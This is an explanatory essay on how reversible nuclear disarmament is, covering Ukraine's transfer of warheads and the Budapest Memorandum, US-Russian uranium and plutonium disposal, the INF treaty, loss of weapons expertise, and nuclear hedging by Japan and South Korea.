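Control stayed in Moscow because the Soviet Union had designed the command system to be run from there. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, explains in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022) that command lines ran directly from the units in Ukraine to Moscow, bypassing the Ukrainian authorities. On 25 December 1991 the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Five days later, leaders of the former Soviet republics settled that the Russian president would decide on any use of the weapons, in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

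Both governments later said that a launch from Ukraine required orders from Russian headquarters and from the Ukrainian president. One participant in the negotiations recalled Kravchuk holding out an envelope that he said contained launch codes. Even if the arrangement worked as described, Kravchuk could prevent a launch but not order one on his own.

Ukraine gained custody of the warheads from 1992, as Soviet troops who stayed in the country, including those guarding warheads, took an oath to the new state. American officials assumed that Russians still guarded the storage bunkers until autumn 1993, when Ukrainian officials asked them in an offhand conversation why they thought so. The Russian military seemed unworried because its officers had served alongside the Ukrainians now in charge, but it had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

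Ukraine claimed ownership of the nuclear weapons on the grounds that it, like Russia, was a successor to the Soviet Union. The former republics had divided conventional weapons on this principle, each keeping what was on its territory. Budjeryn argues in *Looking Back*, an article for the twentieth anniversary of Ukraine's entry into the NPT, that the claim began as a demand for equal standing with Russia, though it is usually seen as a bid for more compensation. The two aims were compatible, since an owner can expect compensation. But the NPT recognises only states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and an owner with no operational control fitted neither category. Russian negotiators said that Ukraine could not join the treaty if it owned the weapons.

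### What an independent arsenal would have needed

Ukraine had a strong missile industry. A factory at Pavlohrad had built the SS-24s, and Russia depended on Ukrainian industry to maintain some of its own missiles. Leonid Kuchma, who became president in 1994, had run a large rocket factory. Ukraine also had nuclear scientists and experienced missile officers. But it had no plants for designing or producing warheads, no complete fuel cycle for making its own fissile material and no nuclear test site. Its SS-19s depended on factories in Russia.

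Shortly after independence, senior officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day with officials from the foreign and defence ministries discussing what it would take to keep some of the weapons. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would reach that limit by the late 1990s. Replacing them would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was shrinking. The government never mentioned this review in public. Pifer suspects that disclosing it would have weakened the government's bargaining position.

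Published estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed are vague, partly because it faced two tasks. The quicker one was taking control of the existing weapons, which Budjeryn told Arms Control Today that Ukraine could technically have done "with some effort". American officials thought at the time that Ukraine might be able to do this, but considered Russian warnings about it overstated.

Replacing the warheads as they expired would have taken longer. In the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, a 2020 conference report, Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn write that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme "in a relatively short time", but they give no figure. Mayhew and colleagues estimate that a factory for warhead cores takes several years to build. If so, Ukraine could have started one in 1993 and finished it at about the time many of its warheads expired.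 It could have reused their fissile material, so it would not have needed an enrichment plant immediately. Ukraine could therefore have succeeded, but only if nobody interfered and its funding lasted.

### From Lisbon to the last train

Ukraine renounced nuclear weapons before it was independent. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire them. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Politicians who wanted independence also doubted they could achieve it while Moscow commanded nuclear forces on their territory.

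In May 1992 Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The protocol made the four former Soviet states parties to START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces. It also committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter, Kravchuk promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years.

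The Rada was less willing. In July 1993 it voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons. In September Kravchuk and Yeltsin announced a deal at Massandra in Crimea, but it collapsed almost immediately, partly because of a dispute over whether Ukraine had agreed to transfer "all" the warheads. In November the Rada ratified START I with conditions, one of which would have required Ukraine to give up only 36% of its launchers and 42% of its warheads.

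The United States then brokered the Trilateral Statement, which Kravchuk, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton signed on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia agreed to compensate it for the highly enriched uranium inside them with low-enriched fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling and advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries.

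The presidents made two further commitments in private letters. Kravchuk promised to finish the transfer by 1 June 1996, a date he didn't want to defend in the Rada. Yeltsin promised to pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads, but kept this quiet because other former Soviet republics might have asked for the same. Russia paid by writing off Ukrainian energy debt.

Ukraine and Russia exchanged warheads for fuel in instalments. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to deliver at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian experts could watch the dismantling in Russia to confirm that nobody reused the warheads. If one side stopped delivering, the other could stop too. In May 1996 a disagreement over the debt write-off nearly delayed the final shipments, but the governments settled it. The last two trains left on 31 May, one day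 before the deadline.

Ukraine's entry into the NPT was almost as difficult. In November 1994 the Rada approved it by 301 votes to 8, in a resolution that still described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear arms. Russia refused to accept this wording. American diplomats suggested that the Ukrainian government attach a note saying that the country was joining without nuclear weapons, and the parties agreed on the text only hours before the signing ceremony in Budapest on 5 December.

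### Assurances and guarantees

In the Budapest Memorandum the United States, Russia and Britain made six commitments to Ukraine:

- to respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- to refrain from the threat or use of force against it;
- to refrain from economic coercion;
- to seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
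- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
- to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

Few of these commitments were new. James Baker, the American secretary of state in 1992, had agreed to offer assurances only because they repeated what the United States had already promised under the NPT and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on European security. The main addition was the duty to consult. The clause on the Security Council did not cover an invasion with conventional weapons, and Russia could veto any Council resolution anyway.

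American officials insisted on calling these commitments "assurances" rather than "guarantees". They used "guarantee" to mean a binding commitment to defend another country, like the one the United States has given its NATO allies. A guarantee to Ukraine would probably have needed a Senate vote. An assurance was a political promise, and the memorandum set no penalty for breaking it. Ukrainian and Russian have one word for both, so when the delegations checked the translations of the Trilateral Statement in January 1994, the Americans read into the record that the word meant "assurance" in all three languages. The other delegations confirmed this.

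The Ukrainian government knew that the United States had not promised to send troops. In *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, an interview with David Averre (2026), Pifer recalls that Ukrainian officials asked what the United States would do if Russia broke its word. They were told that the United States would act but was "not sending the 82nd Airborne", an American paratroop division, and nobody discussed what the action would be.

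Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, has given two accounts of what he expected. According to Budjeryn, he said soon after the ceremony that if Russia went into Crimea "no one will even raise an eyebrow". In 2026 he told Averre that he would never have signed a document that was doomed to fail, and that he could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. Both accounts can be true if he expected little help from the West but trusted Yeltsin enough to think Ukraine would not need it.

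### Whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons

The best-known argument for keeping the warheads came before the transfer, in the summer of 1993, when the political scientist John Mearsheimer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine needed its own nuclear deterrent. He reasoned that conventional forces could not protect Ukraine from a nuclear-armed Russia and that no other country would give it a meaningful security guarantee. Some officials in the George H.W. Bush administration had held similar views, but none of them challenged Baker, who wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union.

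Mearsheimer was right about the guarantee. The record on conventional defence is more mixed. Ukraine has resisted a full-scale invasion for almost five years, but with enormous losses and extensive foreign help.

In *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by Stanford's CISAC for the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, Pifer argues that keeping the warheads would have forced Ukraine to pay for a whole weapons industry while losing Western aid and cheap international loans. He also argues that Russia might have gone to war in 1994 to stop it, and that Ukraine would have fought alone. Even if Ukraine had built a working arsenal, a Russian first strike could have destroyed most of it, while Ukraine could not have done the same to Russia.

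Budjeryn adds that the intercontinental missiles were a poor deterrent against a neighbour. They had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, and she doubts that a threat to Vladivostok, on Russia's Pacific coast, would have been credible. Her point does not apply to the air-launched cruise missiles, but the Russians had removed the firing devices from the warheads for those.

Some arguments against keeping the weapons have weakened. In 2011 Pifer asked what security purpose they would have served, since few people in the 1990s saw a risk of a major clash with Russia. By the thirtieth anniversary he accepted that many Ukrainians might now find the costs of an arsenal bearable. A stronger objection is that Russia might have attacked while Ukraine was still trying to build a deterrent. Budjeryn and Bunn think it very possible that Ukraine would not be independent today if it had tried to seize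 control of the weapons. A finished arsenal might well have deterred the 2022 invasion, but Ukraine would first have had to get through several years with weapons it could not yet use, a collapsing economy and no allies.

Ukrainians with first-hand knowledge still disagree about giving up the weapons. Yuriy Kostenko, the minister who negotiated with Russia in 1993, says in LB.ua's *Юрій Костенко* (2026) that the war would not have started if Ukraine had kept them. General Nazarov says in Ukrinform's *Зберегти ядерний арсенал Україна могла стратегічно, але не економічно* (2026) that the country lacked the economic, technical and organisational means to keep them.

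### Two invasions and the debate on rearming

After 1996 Ukraine still had some highly enriched uranium at civil research institutes. It agreed in 2010 to give up this material, and the last of it went to Russia in March 2012. South Africa has kept its highly enriched uranium. Ukraine kept its nuclear power stations, its scientists and much of its rocket industry, but no longer had material it could quickly turn into a weapon.

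Two years later Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine, the United States and Britain used the consultation clause for the first time and met in Paris on 5 March 2014. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea and then supported a war in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 it invaded the whole country.

The United States and Britain met the literal terms of the memorandum, which did not oblige them to fight. By the end of 2024 the United States had provided well over $100 billion in military and financial aid. Budjeryn regrets that Western governments rarely presented their help as something they owed Ukraine under the memorandum, because doing so would have shown other countries that such promises matter.

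In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine would have either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance such as NATO. He soon explained that he had no plans to build a bomb. Experts interviewed by the Kyiv Independent disagreed about whether he should. The historian Anton Liagusha favoured developing nuclear weapons, arguing that Ukrainians had little left to lose. Liviu Horovitz, a specialist in nuclear deterrence, thought that an arsenal would probably have helped Ukraine but saw no way to get one soon. Fabian Hoffmann, a defence researcher, said that Ukraine had no plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium and would need "months, if not years" to build them.

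Hoffmann's estimate covers only the construction of the plants, and an arsenal would take longer. Even if Ukraine wanted just one weapon, building it would take much longer than detection and response. IAEA inspectors would probably notice the work. Russia is already bombing the country and, as Hoffmann points out, would have every reason to strike first. Ukraine's disarmament is so hard to reverse because Russia would respond quickly.

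By late 2026 the discussion had moved towards relying on another country's nuclear weapons. In an interview published on 6 December, Zelensky said he wanted Ukraine under Britain's nuclear umbrella, meaning a British promise to protect it with nuclear weapons. "Nobody in Ukraine now trusts in something like just paper," he said, according to Meduza's *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to be covered by Britain's nuclear umbrella* (2026).

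A nuclear umbrella is also a promise, and its value depends on what Britain would do. American envoys have offered guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5, but even that article lets each ally decide how to respond to an attack. Kuchma now wants any new agreement to specify who does what and in which circumstances.

### Surrendered assets and revocable promises

Ukraine could not undo its part of the bargain after the last train left, because it had no means of getting the warheads back and no factory to make others. Russia dismantled the warheads, and Ukrainian power stations used up the fuel that Kyiv received in return. Russia, however, could break its promises at any time with few immediate consequences. The breach was obvious within days, but detecting it helped Ukraine little because nobody had agreed on a response.

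The fuel deliveries and debt relief worked much better than the security promises, probably because of their timing. Russia had a reason to provide both as long as some warheads were still in Ukraine. The security promises had no end date, and Ukraine lost its means of enforcing them just when it began to depend on them. Ukraine also gave the warheads to the country it most feared, whereas a government or company giving up a lead in AI might place its assets with a third party.

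A better bargain may not have been available. Pifer says the United States and Britain would not have given firmer guarantees, and the warheads were losing value every year. Ukraine also gained about two decades of peace, along with aid and closer relations with the West. But the outcome has made similar bargains harder to offer. Budjeryn asks what anyone could now promise North Korea in return for its weapons. Britain signed the memorandum, yet its defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told parliament that anyone who doubts the folly of unilateral disarmament should look at Ukraine, according to Kommersant's *Глава Минобороны Великобритании пожалел об отказе Украины от ядерного оружия* (2026).

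## The United States and Russia: bomb material, missiles and know-how after reductions

While Russia was dismantling the warheads it had received from Ukraine, it was also cutting its own, much larger arsenal, and the United States was doing the same. Neither country intended to disarm, and they still have roughly 8,000 warheads between them, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate cited by The Moscow Times (2025). But both gave up bomb material, missiles and weapons plants on a scale that no smaller nuclear power could match. Some of the material is gone for good and some is still in storage. The missiles have come back, while the skills, at least in the United States, have declined more than the government wanted.

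### Weapons uranium as reactor fuel

In February 1993 the two governments agreed that Russia would take 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads, dilute it to the low enrichment that power stations use, and sell it to the United States. The $8 billion programme, often called Megatons to Megawatts, ran for two decades and met its target. The last cylinders left the port of Baltimore for a plant in Kentucky on 10 December 2013, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). By then the American buyer, USEC, had received more than 14,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

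A simple mass balance explains how 500 tonnes became 14,000. Blending neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so for every batch

(weapons uranium × its enrichment) + (blending uranium × its enrichment) = fuel × its enrichment

Suppose a plant mixes weapons uranium enriched to 90%, the level in the agreement, with uranium enriched to 1.5% to make fuel at 4.5%. The last two figures are illustrative. The weapons uranium is 85.5 percentage points above the fuel's enrichment and the blending uranium is 3 points below it, so each tonne of weapons uranium needs 85.5 ÷ 3 = 28.5 tonnes of blending uranium and makes 29.5 tonnes of fuel. At that rate, the 500 tonnes of weapons uranium in the agreement would make 14,750 tonnes of fuel, close to what USEC received.

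The amount of fuel made from each tonne of weapons uranium stayed steady throughout. By the end of 1998, 51 tonnes of weapons uranium had become 1,487 tonnes of fuel, a ratio of about 1 to 29, according to a 1999 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. By August 2005, more than 250 tonnes had become more than 7,000, according to Benton, Decman and Leich in *TRANSPARENCY*.

The delivered fuel could not prove that Russia was using up weapons uranium, because Russia could have made the same fuel from natural uranium and kept its weapons material. American monitors therefore had to see the process. *HEU Transparency Program*, a conference paper on the monitoring office in Russia, reports that the governments did not want the rigid procedures of earlier arms control treaties. They agreed instead on "transparency measures" at four plants in closed Russian nuclear cities. Monitors could look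 at containers holding parts from dismantled weapons and take certain measurements with equipment that both sides had accepted because it did not reveal classified information.

Another conference paper, *U.S. Transparency monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU purchase agreement*, dates the start of monitoring to February 1996, eight months after the first deliveries. All four plants processed material, so U.S. monitors there could follow uranium from a container to a blending pipe but did not see Russia taking warheads apart. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 warheads. That is 25 kg per warhead, which looks like a conversion rate rather than a count. This hardly mattered for the purpose of the agreement, since both sides wanted the uranium to stop being weapons uranium.

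Dilution alone would not have made that permanent, because Russia has large enrichment plants and uranium at 4.5% needs much less work to reach weapons grade than natural uranium does. The sale put the material out of reach. The uranium went to the United States, where it supplied about a tenth of the electricity at one time, and reactors used up most of the uranium-235. Russia can never get that material back, but it could still make more, and it sold only what it did not need for the weapons it was keeping.

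### The dispute over plutonium

In 2000 the two countries signed a matching agreement, the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. Each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium that it no longer needed for defence. American officials estimated that the combined 68 tonnes was enough for around 17,000 weapons, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

Plutonium is harder to dispose of than enriched uranium. Enriched uranium can be diluted with less enriched uranium, and only an enrichment plant can reverse the process. No comparable method is practical for plutonium, which is normally mixed with other elements and can be chemically separated from them.

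The negotiators used a 1994 proposal by the US National Academy of Sciences to decide how difficult it should be to reuse surplus plutonium in weapons. Mayhew and colleagues quote the proposal's aim, which became known as the spent fuel standard: to make surplus plutonium "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. Spent fuel already contained far more plutonium than the surplus stocks did, and the amount was growing, so there was little point in making the weapons plutonium much harder to reach. Spent fuel is also so radioactive that extracting its plutonium requires a heavily shielded reprocessing plant.

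The standard is a good defence against thieves, who don't have reprocessing plants, but a weaker one against Russia, which has them. The radioactivity also falls over the decades, making a thief's task easier.

The agreement allowed two methods, and both met the standard in roughly the same way. A country could make the plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel and burn it in a reactor, or lock it up with highly radioactive waste. Mixed-oxide fuel then drew strong criticism in the United States, and the government came to prefer "dilute and dispose", in which workers mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it deep underground. Russia objected that the plutonium would still be weapons-grade and that the Americans could dig it up and separate it.

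Russia was right about the chemistry, because a reactor changes the plutonium itself and surrounds it with radioactive waste products, while dilution does neither. But irreversibility also depends on time and the chance of detection. Burial does fairly well on both, because reopening a deep repository and removing thousands of drums would be slow and hard to hide. The two governments weighted the same criteria differently, and the agreement did not specify which mattered most.

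The IAEA's members faced this problem in 1964, when they discussed which material should count as "practically irrecoverable" and so no longer need safeguards. They pointed out that some ways of recovering material "might be technically feasible but economically unacceptable", and wanted an economic test as well as a technical one. Consultants tried to devise an economic test in 1989 but could not work out what "uneconomic to recover" would mean in practice.

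Mayhew and colleagues think the lack of a formal definition of "irrecoverable" was probably intentional. That makes sense, because whether material can be recovered depends on who is trying to recover it. No power company would pay to extract a few kilograms of plutonium from drums of waste, but a government that wanted a bomb might think it cheap. The IAEA now adjusts its inspections to each country's circumstances, including its nuclear plants. By that logic, the same drum could be irrecoverable in one country but not in another, and the term would be hardest to apply in the United States and Russia.

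Russia left the plutonium agreement before the argument was settled. It had ratified the agreement only in 2011. On 3 October 2016 President Vladimir Putin suspended it, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its "inability" to meet its obligations, according to Reif's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (2016). On 27 October 2025 he signed a law withdrawing from it, according to Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025). Before the vote on withdrawal, a senior member of the Russian parliament said the country could reconsider if the Americans "behave well".

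Putin's 2016 decree also banned the use of plutonium covered by the agreement in weapons or for any other military purpose. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes in *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) that the new law neither revokes nor mentions the decree, so the ban appears to stand, although its legal status is unclear. The US Department of Energy made plutonium available to industry that same month, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025).

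A presidential decree keeps Russia's 34 tonnes of plutonium out of weapons, and another decree could change that in a day. Outside checks would make the pledge more credible. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA designed a way for inspectors to confirm that material removed from weapons was not returned to them, even when its form was secret. Both defence establishments could accept the method, but it was never fully put into practice.

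Money probably explains much of the difference between the two agreements. Russia had a buyer for its uranium and earned money from every shipment. Plutonium fuel is expensive to make, so both governments would have had to pay for years to destroy something they could store for much less. Timing mattered too. Most of the weapons uranium had been shipped before relations collapsed, and nothing that happened later could undo those shipments. The plutonium agreement took eleven years to ratify and was suspended five years after that.

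### Missiles destroyed and replaced

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than either agreement on material because it abolished a whole class of weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty specified how to dismantle the missiles and launchers. Each side gave the other regular data on its missiles from production to destruction, and inspectors visited sites and monitored missile factories. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, was supposed to resolve disputes.

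Destruction took three years. Inspections continued for another ten and then stopped in 2001, partly to save money. The ban had no end date, so each side then had to check on the other mostly through satellites and intelligence.

Mayhew and colleagues see the end of inspections as the treaty's main weakness. Suspicions of cheating grew once inspectors could no longer visit factories to settle them, and the governments made poor use of the commission. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in August 2019. Under the timing test for disarmament, ending inspections lengthened the time needed to detect a violation but not the time needed to commit one.

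The ban was also easy to reverse because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Both countries kept designing and building those, including cruise missiles with the same ranges as the banned missiles. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a formerly banned range on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. By 2025, according to Mayhew and colleagues, both countries planned to deploy such missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

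The treaty succeeded in keeping an entire class of missile out of Europe for about three decades, but destroying the old missiles had little effect on how long it lasted. Neither country needed to rebuild them, because both still had the industry to make newer ones. Russia also had a motive to do so that was unrelated to nuclear weapons, since it had been interested in long-range conventional missiles since around 2000.

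Bombers caused a milder form of the same problem. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range forces, each country could convert nuclear bombers to conventional use if the other was satisfied with the result. Russia worried that the United States could convert its bombers back, though it accepted that this would take time and effort. The two countries never fully resolved the dispute, but the treaty still worked.

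### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons can to some extent be uninvented, contrary to the common view. Nuclear physics will remain in textbooks, but designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey, like riding a bicycle. People pass this skill on only by working alongside others. If a country stops designing weapons and trains no successors, the skill is lost when the last designers die, and anyone who starts again must partly reinvent the weapon.

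Most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is historical. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they write that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected to have trouble producing the material, but not turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

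Later bomb programs that could draw on existing designs or equipment were not much faster than the American one. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also tried to copy it, with the help of scientists who had worked on it, and took longer still. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad in the 1980s but needed time to learn how to use it, and had not built a bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

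MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time, and the number was falling.

The history is weaker evidence than it looks. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and nobody can say how much of the four years went to that and how much to learning to make the bomb. The case could even support the opposite conclusion, because a ruined country nearly matched the pace of the richest one, and Fuchs's documents may be part of the reason. The interviews are better evidence, but they concern advanced modern warheads, and a government that wanted only a crude bomb would need far less skill.

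An obvious objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is that a second builder, unlike the Manhattan Project, knows that a bomb is possible, can skip some of the dead ends, and can buy better tools than anyone had in 1945. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly accept this. They agree that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly, and mention that South Africa to some extent did so. Their argument still holds as a claim about time and difficulty. A disarmed state would need longer than its old blueprints suggest, and a modern arsenal would take much longer to rebuild than a few crude bombs.

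### Fogbank

In the 2000s, the United States was refurbishing the W76, a warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles, and needed new supplies of a secret material called Fogbank. It had made Fogbank before, but GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, recognised that it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to do so again.

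To prepare for this, the agency planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an alternative material. But the new plant opened about a year late because its schedule was unrealistic and officials disagreed about safety rules. The agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and developed the alternative only at a late stage. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008, and the agency spent $69 million fixing the production problems.

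Newspapers treated the episode as proof that expertise was dying out with the Cold War generation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, replied that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. The audit partly supports both views. GAO blamed management for the delay and the cost, and thought a better-run programme might have avoided them. But the agency would not have faced the problem if it had still known how to make the material.

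What strikes me as more important for disarmament is how small the damage was.

Relearning the lost skill was inconvenient but affordable. It caused a delay of about a year and cost $69 million, about 3% of the roughly $2.1 billion that the agency spent on refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008.

However, the United States could draw on its laboratories and other plants, which were all working, and on thousands of old weapons that it could study or strip for parts. When the agency failed to produce a substitute for a critical material in another weapon, the B61 bomb, it could take the original material from bombs it was retiring, which helped it finish on schedule. A disarmed state would have no old bombs to strip, and it would face many problems like Fogbank at the same time.

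### Losing the ability to test

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 but meant to keep the ability to resume. According to Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a presidential directive required the Department of Energy from 1993 to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises there, and maintained a list of retired specialists to call on.

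The skills faded anyway. In 2021 researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the country would have trouble meeting this deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer used. They quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who said that testing would "in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted much the same for weapons design.

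Former weapons officials have some reason to give a bleak account, since it helps the case for more funding. The government's figures are more mixed. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months if it waived some of the usual procedures, a fully instrumented one 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability 60 months. The country could apparently still set off a bomb within a year. The main loss was the ability to learn much from the explosion, which might not matter to a government that only wanted to show its rivals that it could test.

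### Work for Soviet weapons scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union raised the opposite worry, that skills would spread rather than disappear. Thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians had spent their careers on Soviet weapons, and many faced unemployment. American officials feared that some would sell what they knew to other governments or to terrorists.

The United States helped to fund civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in Moscow in 1992, supported their peaceful research, and a similar centre in Kyiv did the same in Ukraine. The Nuclear Cities Initiative of 1998 tried to bring commercial business to the closed cities where Russia made its nuclear weapons. Agahi (2026) explains in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that nobody expected the scientists to forget their expertise, so the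 aim was to give them somewhere else to use it and keep poverty from pushing them into selling it. South Africa had no such scheme for the staff it laid off, and 16 of them threatened to sell secrets.

It is hard to tell how well this worked, because when a scientist never sold anything, there is no evidence of whether a research grant was the reason. Ritchie notes that the programmes aimed directly at eliminating weapons and material did better than some of the others. The schemes did little to reduce Russia's own latent capability, and may have helped to preserve it, because they kept skilled people in scientific work and often in the same cities. Keeping weapons teams employed and together makes their know-how less likely to spread, but also less likely to die out. In the 1990s the United States was more afraid of the spread, which was probably the right priority with the Soviet state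 falling apart.

### Taking a weapons complex apart

Ritchie argues that disarmament should aim at the whole system that produces weapons. He describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The complex lasts only if governments keep paying for it, recruits keep joining, and politicians keep believing that it matters. When that support ends, the complex starts to break down.

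He distinguishes two stages. In weak decline, a country stops making or using the technology but the parts of the system remain, so restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, the plants have closed, the records have disappeared and the people who knew the work have retired or died. A country can still come back from this, but with great difficulty.

The United States lost some of its ability to make nuclear weapons in the 1990s, although no one had ordered this. The Soviet threat had been the main reason for the weapons, and when it vanished, senior officials lost interest. The Pentagon eliminated or downgraded nuclear posts, and ambitious officers looked for other careers. Plants closed because of safety and environmental violations. When Rocky Flats, the factory that made warhead cores, shut down, the United States had to stop producing its newest submarine warhead. Officials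 later estimated that re-establishing the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. That is much longer than the "several years" Mayhew and colleagues allow for replacing such a factory, although a country in a hurry would work faster than in peacetime.

Critics in Congress called the decline "erosion by design". The government eventually stopped it by spending heavily on laboratories, computers and experiments that could stand in for nuclear tests. Ritchie argues that if the richest nuclear power struggled to maintain its weapons complex while it still had thousands of warheads to look after, a disarmed state would find it harder to keep one in reserve. He therefore doubts that countries in a disarmed world could long remain ready to rearm quickly.

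The American case only partly supports Ritchie's argument, because the United States never tried to disarm and reversed the decline once it became worried. A disarmed state could do the same if a new threat appeared, and it would then have a reason to spend whatever it took. Ritchie accepts that a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons. He proposes making the decline deliberate, with new institutions to manage it and a lasting change in how people see the weapons, so that rearming would come to seem as unthinkable as bringing back slavery. This would reduce the desire to rearm as well as the ability, but it would take decades, and in the meantime a government could not prove to its rivals that the change was real.

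## Japan and South Korea: the ability to build weapons without building them

Japan has never had a nuclear weapon, but it could probably build one sooner than South Africa could rebuild one. Its capability comes from a civil nuclear industry that is legal under the NPT and open to IAEA inspectors. South Korea started a weapons programme in the 1970s, dropped it under American pressure, and now wants some of the technology that Japan already has. A disarmed state that kept its civil nuclear industry might closely resemble one of these countries.

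### Latency and hedging

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of countries to get the bomb. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2003) gives hedging as one reason so few did. It defines hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, the option of building nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years. Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran, who have studied Iran's programme, call it "latency with intent".

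Intent separates a hedging state from one that simply has a large nuclear industry. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) use "latency" only for capability that a country develops without any plan for weapons. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, uses the term in its broader and more common sense, regardless of motive. Levite and Dalton also describe a "threshold" state, an advanced hedger that could have a nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to build one.

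The political scientist Vipin Narang divides hedgers into three types. Technical hedgers acquire useful technology without having decided much about weapons. Insurance hedgers shorten the time they would need to build a weapon, in case an ally abandons them or a threat suddenly grows. Hard hedgers have done much of the work on a weapon but are holding back for political reasons. Narang treats Japan as an insurance hedger.

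Levite and Dalton list five things a threshold state needs: fissile material, the ability to make it into a warhead, a means of delivery, military arrangements for using the weapon, and a political strategy for holding the option. Civil programmes can produce fissile material and space programmes produce rockets, so neither proves much about intent. Work on warheads, military units training to handle them, or uranium enriched beyond any plausible civil use would be much better evidence. The IAEA monitors nuclear material, but no international body has a mandate to watch for the rest.

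Secrecy is another warning sign. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, identified 31 countries that had built enrichment or reprocessing plants. Of these, 21 had built at least one in secret, and all 21 arguably had weapons programmes. Building a plant openly does not prove good intentions, and intentions can change. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, think it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, for outsiders to be certain of a country's intentions.

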